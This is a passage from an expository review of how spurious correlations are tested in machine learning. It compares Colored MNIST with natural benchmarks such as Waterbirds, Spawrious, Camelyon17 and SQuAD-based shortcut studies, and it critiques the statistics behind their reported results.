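Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained on the synthetic data. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85% to 48% when the sentence pattern came from another area. With the same kind of wording, Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% whether or not the pattern came from another area, but it lost 45 points with opposites. Its scores on this task are all close to multiples of one-sixth or one-ninth, which suggests that they are based on very few test items.

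### Misleading images in fine-tuning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, ran a sweep on models that answer questions about images. They searched GPT-4o's wrong answers for cases where a misleading cue seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. This gave 124 types of cue, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones.

In one experiment, two models were fine-tuned on a mixture of misleading synthetic images and ordinary images, with the misleading share raised from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The test images had types of cue absent from the fine-tuning data. As the misleading share grew, both models got better at the misleading images and worse at the ordinary ones.

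Yang and colleagues show the sweep only as a plot, but they report numbers for a closely related experiment. The mixed set in that experiment combines all the misleading and ordinary training images, so it is about twice as large as either set alone. Accuracies are in percent, and the misleading test images are the original ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B: misleading | Ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: misleading | Ordinary |
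|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary images | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Mixed | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |

Compared with training on ordinary images only, training on the mixed set produces about 70% of the gain that purely misleading data does, with less than half the loss. The mixture therefore looks like the better choice, although its extra training images may explain some of the advantage. Each test set has only about 25 original images, so one image changes the score of a single run by about 4 points.

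Yang and colleagues suggest that the models need shortcuts to do well on ordinary images, but overcorrection could produce the same loss of accuracy. If every fine-tuning image contains a cue that points to a wrong answer, a model can succeed by avoiding the most obvious answer, which is usually right on ordinary images. Such a model would be like a Colored MNIST model that uses color in reverse.

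The loss could also come from general damage caused by training on synthetic images. To verify their cases, Yang and colleagues had already made matching synthetic images without the misleading cues. Fine-tuning on those would show how much of the loss comes from the cues.

### What is harder than with digits

A Colored MNIST network starts from random weights, so the experimenter knows every correlation it has been exposed to. But a pretrained model has already learned preferences from data that nobody has fully described. Even when the cue is known to be misleading in 20% of the fine-tuning data, the model's total exposure to it remains unknown. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to label such cues throughout web-scale training data.

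The missing information can also limit attempts to correct a model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the misleading cue in a text, collect the model's predictions for the different versions and take a weighted average. They prove that a suitable choice of weights gives the best predictor that ignores the cue. But those weights depend on the training distribution, and in general they can't be calculated from the trained model and unlabeled test data alone. Their practical method chooses among several weightings and comes close to the performance of models fine-tuned on data where the cue is uninformative.

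It is also difficult to change one cue at a time in text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" was linked to fairly high ratings in training and the link was reversed at test. (Training the models to agree with themselves had almost no systematic effect on this shortcut.) Reviews that mention ambiance may also be longer or describe more expensive restaurants, and deleting the word leaves those cues in place.

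For the same reason, text has no real equivalent of the grayscale control, which removes a digit's color and leaves its shape intact. Nobody can remove the grammar from a sentence and keep its meaning. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It takes texts that contain a cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, measures how often the classifier predicts that label anyway, and compares this rate with the rate for texts without the cue. A significantly higher rate is a reason to test the cue further with edited texts, but something else that the texts with the cue have in common could also explain it.

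Edited examples need enough repetitions to be informative. Yang and colleagues tested three models on ten images with a cue and ten without it, and kept a case if at least one model was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue. If the cue had no effect and each model independently had a 50% chance of getting any image right, a given model would show such a difference 13% of the time, and at least one of the three would do so about 34% of the time. The share of false cases is probably lower, because human reviewers had already screened the cases and real errors are less random than this, but larger groups of images would have reduced the risk.

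## Whether results agree across benchmarks and carry over to natural data

A method that does well on Colored MNIST is useful in practice only if it also handles other spurious correlations, and published comparisons give reasons to doubt that such methods do. *OoD-Bench* (2022) reports that researchers have claimed that each of many algorithms beat all its predecessors, but only on one kind of benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found that the best methods often differ between benchmarks.

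Their most striking example compares Waterbirds with NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, is the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks correlate negatively.

The rankings are probably noisy. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods again, a different one (LISA, which trains on blends of images) came first on Waterbirds. On NICO++, three of their scores were 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These are multiples of 1/45, as they would be if each score came from three runs on a worst group of only 15 images. In that case, the best of the three scores would reflect only two more correct answers out of 45 than the worst.

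The correlation between NICO++ and Waterbirds is negative, whereas noise would push it toward zero. A better explanation is that the benchmarks test different things. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine datasets and finds that its own has the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift. Waterbirds tests whether a model can classify images correctly despite a misleading background. A method can easily be good at one task and bad at the other, so averaging its two scores would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful information.

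### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

1. Ordinary training does worse on some groups of images than on others.
2. Different methods get different scores.
3. The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of similarity. They define it by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task, which they measure by training two copies of a network. One copy uses ERM. The other gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which removes most of the incentive to use the misleading feature. The statistic K compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

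K = log [ P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ERM model) ].

K is near zero if reweighting makes no difference, and large if the ERM model does much worse on that group. K also depends on what the network can learn, which a count of how often color and label agree does not capture. For example, a network given only grayscale images cannot use color, however strongly color and label are correlated.

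As a check, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair color correlates with gender. K fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, and rose when they covered the birds. Changing the learning rate or batch size had little effect on how the datasets compared.

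| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of scores across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others declines as their K values move apart, so a higher number is better. ImageNetBG, which contains ImageNet objects whose backgrounds correlate with their class, fails all three requirements. Colored MNIST meets all three and has the largest spread across groups of the 11 benchmarks. The evidence on the third requirement is more limited than the rest, because each value in the last column comes from comparisons with only a few other benchmarks.

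For Colored MNIST, the ideal learner's K can be calculated from how the dataset is built. This calculation assumes natural logarithms and takes K to be an average per image, as the small reported values suggest. With 25% label noise, a learner that combines shape and color should give a K of 0.71 at p_train = 0.2 and 0.96 at 0.15. The measured 0.80 lies between them. Lowering p_train to 0.10 would give 1.31, almost the same as Waterbirds, and about 0.03 would match CelebA. A designer can therefore give Colored MNIST the same K as a set of photographs. Researchers could then usefully test whether the two also rank methods the same way.

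### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, or over those that met the requirements. The closest-benchmark rule gave the highest worst-group accuracy in five of the eight cases, including one tie.

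The rule looks weaker when judged by the size of its gains and losses. On average, the methods it chose scored about half a point lower than those chosen by their average over valid benchmarks. Most of the loss comes from MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Its closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, where LISA had done best, so the rule chose LISA, which scored 72.3% on MetaShift. ReSample, the method with the best average over valid benchmarks, scored 80.0%.

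This was the only case in which Colored MNIST was used as a guide to another dataset, but it is a poor test of the idea. The K values were not very close (0.80 and 0.18). LISA also scored only 0.1 points higher than ReSample on Colored MNIST (71.1% to 71.0%), so choosing between them was nearly arbitrary. A rule that treated such small differences as ties would have kept both methods for further testing.

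These results support discarding benchmarks on which ERM has no weak group, choosing benchmarks whose misleading feature works like the one in the target data, and distrusting small differences at the top of a ranking. They give much less support for relying on K alone. K also requires group labels, which natural data often lacks.

### Realistic images with a known correlation

Some researchers have tried to make the images realistic while still controlling the correlation. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call Colored MNIST "over-simplistic" because natural backgrounds are much more complex than a color. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location, and used a captioning model to help remove pictures without a visible dog.

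In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a location shared by all four breeds. At test, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, except at the Medium difficulty level, where corgis appear on snow, which no breed had in training. A model that used only the background would misclassify every image that shows another breed's training background. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share another two, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test.

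Each version has three levels of difficulty. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The CORAL method makes the features' means and covariances similar across environments.

| Version and level | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, Easy | 77.5 | 75.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, Medium | 76.6 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, Hard | 71.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
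| Many-to-many, Easy | 83.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Many-to-many, Medium | 53.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 |
| Many-to-many, Hard | 58.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 |

These levels do not form a severity scale like the color flip rate. The one-to-one levels all use the same percentages and differ only in which breeds are paired with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues chose the pairings by how badly ERM did on them, and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences. The level names also don't always match the difficulty, since ERM with ResNet-50 does better on Hard many-to-many than on Medium many-to-many. Their method could produce a sweep of shift severity if they kept one pairing and varied the 97% and 87%.

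All the methods score 98 to 99% on images like the training data, so ERM loses roughly 20 to 30 points on the one-to-one tests. This drop is far smaller than in the original Colored MNIST and closer to the drop in the version with clean labels, where ERM still reached 82.8% on reversed colors. Label noise may therefore explain more of the difference than the realism of the images does.

IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST mostly disappears on Lynch and colleagues' benchmark. With the smaller ResNet-18, IRM has the lowest average accuracy of six methods, and with ResNet-50 it beats ERM by less than two points on average. However, Lynch and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on held-out training data, and choosing them this way removes IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST too. IRM's results on the two benchmarks may therefore be more consistent than these scores suggest.

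A second experiment used photographs of vehicles. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find buses and trucks. They raised the share of trucks that were white from 0.75 to 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and apparently made white correspondingly rare among buses, although their description of this is ambiguous. In the terms used for Colored MNIST, p_train fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They tested each detector on data with the same color bias and on the original test data.

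Over this range, truck detection improved by 4.2% on the biased test data and fell by 21% on the original data. The 21% is a drop in mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It is probably measured in percentage points, because the same paper reports gains of "15.9–31.4%" over earlier methods, and these fit its results table only as percentage points. In night-time rain, for example, the best earlier method scores 19.2, and the detector without the paper's main addition already scores 42.2, a relative gain of more than 100%.

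This experiment varies how strongly color correlates with vehicle type in natural training images, and accuracy falls as the correlation strengthens, as expected from Colored MNIST. It covers only two vehicle types and four settings. If Li, Xu and colleagues strengthened the correlation by discarding photographs, some of the drop could come from having fewer or less varied training images. Training on a set of the same size, with color unrelated to vehicle type, would show how much.

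### Does better ordinary accuracy bring better OOD accuracy?

In the vehicle experiments, the researchers imposed the color correlation themselves. The best-known evidence suggests that natural shifts often don't do similar harm. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on data like their training data, with their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On satellite images, wildlife photographs, and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. The relationship held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

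The points lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal distribution's scale and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Every model may lose accuracy under the shift, but a rising line means that the models that do best before the shift also tend to do best after it. If this always held, developers could improve OOD accuracy just by improving ordinary accuracy.

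When models differ in how much they use color on Colored MNIST, those with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the reversed test set, because relying more on shape lowers in-distribution accuracy slightly but raises accuracy on the reversed set much more. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also make the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, and includes experiments with small networks on Colored MNIST.

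But if models all rely on color to the same extent and differ only in how well they recognize digits, those that recognize digits better will tend to score higher on both test sets. The slope therefore depends on both the data and the choice of models.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed inverse cases for this reason. They used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumors, whose test images come from a different hospital. Miller and colleagues had already reported a weaker correlation on this dataset.

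Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained just the last layer of each for one to ten epochs with ten new seeds. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 models with an added penalty that encouraged classifiers to rely on different features.

In nearly all ten networks, training the last layer longer raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The decline was obvious in the models trained for diversity, which covered a much wider range. These models also showed a rising trend, which suggests that OOD accuracy improves up to a point and then falls as the model fits the training hospitals more closely. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared and the plot resembled a vertical line that an earlier study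 had reported.

Inverse patterns appeared in four of five other datasets. One contains abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, which a model must sort into 172 categories. Another is Waterbirds, where the measure was worst-group accuracy, so the result provides little evidence about natural shifts.

The Camelyon17 results show that, on natural data, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy can mean choosing one with lower OOD accuracy. They are weaker evidence that this often happens when developers compare models, because the ordinary models differed little in ID accuracy and the clearest declines in OOD accuracy come from models trained specifically to differ from one another. Teney and colleagues would reply that researchers need such models to find out which combinations of ID and OOD accuracy are possible, since different architectures often learn similar features.

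### Failures that the average hides

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide examples on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to search for them. It works in three steps:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, and record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD examples it classifies correctly.
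2. For a given subset size, search for the OOD examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with ID accuracy.
3. Measure the correlation again using models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
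| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over the selected 55,000 images.

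Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use step 3 and several comparisons to partly address the objection that such a search will always find something. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The result also held when the search and the final measurement used different families of architecture, although its strength changed. The procedure found only a small subset in PACS, so it doesn't find a large one everywhere.

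The shares in the table are easy to misread. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This means that their average accuracy over the selected patients was the lowest, not that they misdiagnosed most of those patients.

Suppose better models do worse on 10 images, and every model classifies another 60 correctly. The combined 70 images have nearly the same correlation as the 10, because the extra 60 add the same number of correct answers to every model's total. A large subset can therefore contain many images unrelated to the failure. The correlation also doesn't show how many more mistakes the better models make.

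A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it. In a two-class task, a mislabeled image can have the same effect, because a model that recognizes the true class is marked wrong. The comparison with the most-misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because when nearly every model gets an image "wrong", there is too little variation for a strong correlation in either direction. Label errors are unlikely to explain all the negative correlations, but experts could estimate how many of the selected X-rays are mislabeled by checking a sample.

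The clues about the cause are modest. One group of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differ significantly in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected photographs, but got inconsistent answers.

### Can a benchmark with a rising line test for shortcuts?

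Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature becomes misleading enough in the test data. They derive conditions for this and show that, when the conditions hold, models with higher in-distribution accuracy no longer tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. That trend persists in most of the leading out-of-distribution datasets they examined, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

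Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example involving X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. If a second hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, the model will do well there too, so the change of hospital would make the test look demanding but would not reveal the shortcut.

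This argument could explain why carefully tuned ERM did as well as specialized methods across seven datasets in earlier work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. If the misleading features in most of those datasets remain useful at test time, a method that discards them has little to gain.

A defender of the natural benchmarks could reply that a rising line suggests the features models use often remain helpful when the data change. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A sample of natural shifts can help estimate how often shortcuts cause harm, but benchmarks chosen because they lack a rising line would be a poor basis for that estimate. Testing what a model does when a shortcut fails requires data in which the shortcut fails.

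On the second question, Colored MNIST is well designed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical support for tests in which the non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough relative to noise. Full reversal is unusual in natural data, but it makes a model's dependence on color clear. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events with a similar effect, such as a pandemic.

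The distinction also matters for predicting a model's OOD accuracy without labeled test data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation, which is the situation that Colored MNIST represents. When *ODP-Bench* instead formed groups by object category in PACS, the predicted and actual rankings of models had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

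### OOD scores and measured shortcuts in question answering

If OOD scores reveal reliance on shortcuts, they should rank models in roughly the same order as a direct measurement of that reliance. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. All the models were trained on the SQuAD dataset. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the others.

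One study measured five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to terms from the question. For each shortcut, the study split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. It compared the resulting ranking with rankings by accuracy on SQuAD and on five out-of-distribution datasets.

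The table uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Dataset used to rank models by accuracy | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the OOD datasets are much worse than ordinary SQuAD accuracy at indicating how much a model depends on shortcuts. Even when the rank correlation (τ) is high, the top-ranked model may be a poor choice. The model that scores best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions can depend on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the least dependent model.

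The smaller differences in the table mean little. Most of the published values are consistent with a comparison of about ten models, and with that many, τ would have a standard error of roughly 0.25 if the rankings were unrelated. SQuAD also has an advantage, because the accuracy and the measure of shortcuts both come from its validation questions.

OOD tests can miss shortcuts partly because other datasets contain the same shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of model on different datasets and tested each model for the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, but 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. A model that uses a shared shortcut may therefore do well on both training and OOD data.

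That can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA is also the best guide in the table. The two weakest guides have unusual formats, such as passages with markers between sections. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that these datasets mainly test whether a model can handle the format.

### How natural data differ from Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature, which has two values and is known to its designer, but natural data can contain many such features that people may be unable to name. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that humans have not yet been able to see. Researchers cannot set a flip rate for a feature they have not identified, and methods that need labels for that feature are of little use.

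The reversed test environment is also more extreme than most natural shifts, and no training environment resembles it. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a training environment with a flip rate of 0.3 still left accuracy on the reversed environment very different from the typical result, but adding one with a flip rate of 0.8 made accuracy much more even across environments.

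The behavior of an ideal learner explains this. If the environments are equally large, the first addition gives a pooled color flip rate of 20%, which is below the 25% label noise, so color still predicts the label better than shape does. The second addition gives a rate of 37%, which makes shape the better predictor. A large natural dataset from many sources may already contain enough counterexamples to a spurious correlation to prevent a collapse in accuracy.

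In Colored MNIST, the digits keep the same shapes as the shift grows, but in Terra Incognita a new camera location can change the lighting, the animal's position and how much of it is visible. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe images resembling the training data, where bobcats are centered and in daylight, and a selected subset where they are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Accuracy may then fall because the animal is harder to recognize, even if the model ignores the background. The straight-line relationship between accuracy and the mix of images no longer applies.

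Another difference is whether color provides information about label errors. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) uses both the original Colored MNIST and a variant in which color adds no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. Natural datasets can resemble either. If experts label photographs carefully and the object is clearly visible, the variant is probably the better comparison, and the 2019 scores on the original probably exaggerate how strongly training favors using the background.

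The 2019 experiments used small networks trained from scratch, while practitioners now usually start with a large pretrained model. Pretraining can supply useful features before the model encounters the misleading correlation, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, as CLIP's poor results on noisy digits showed.

When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, accuracy on the selected subsets rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't interpret this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on the ID or OOD images, or might have seen both during pretraining, so the usual distinction between the two may not apply.

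### What a controlled test can establish

Colored MNIST was built to isolate a cause, and it can do that even if its results don't predict accuracy in deployment. When two training sets differ only in color flip rate, any difference in the resulting models' behavior comes from that rate, apart from chance differences between runs. A comparison of two hospitals cannot isolate a cause in this way, because their patients, equipment and labeling practices may all differ.

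A controlled test can also disprove a general claim. For example, a single failure on Colored MNIST refutes the claim that a training method removes dependence on every spurious feature, even though the digits are unrealistic. Success is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the method may work only when there is a single obvious feature to suppress.

*Position*, a paper on clinical AI by Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, similarly argues that benchmarks are valuable for developing methods and screening promising models, but cannot establish that a system is ready for use. Some models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have done well.

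This defense does not extend to method rankings. A ranking on Colored MNIST shows which method best handles one color correlation under one set of training choices. Using it to choose a method for hospital images requires separate evidence that it carries over, and the evidence so far is mixed at best. The relevant test of how a particular hospital's model will perform uses that hospital's patients and reports results separately for groups such as those with and without a chest tube.
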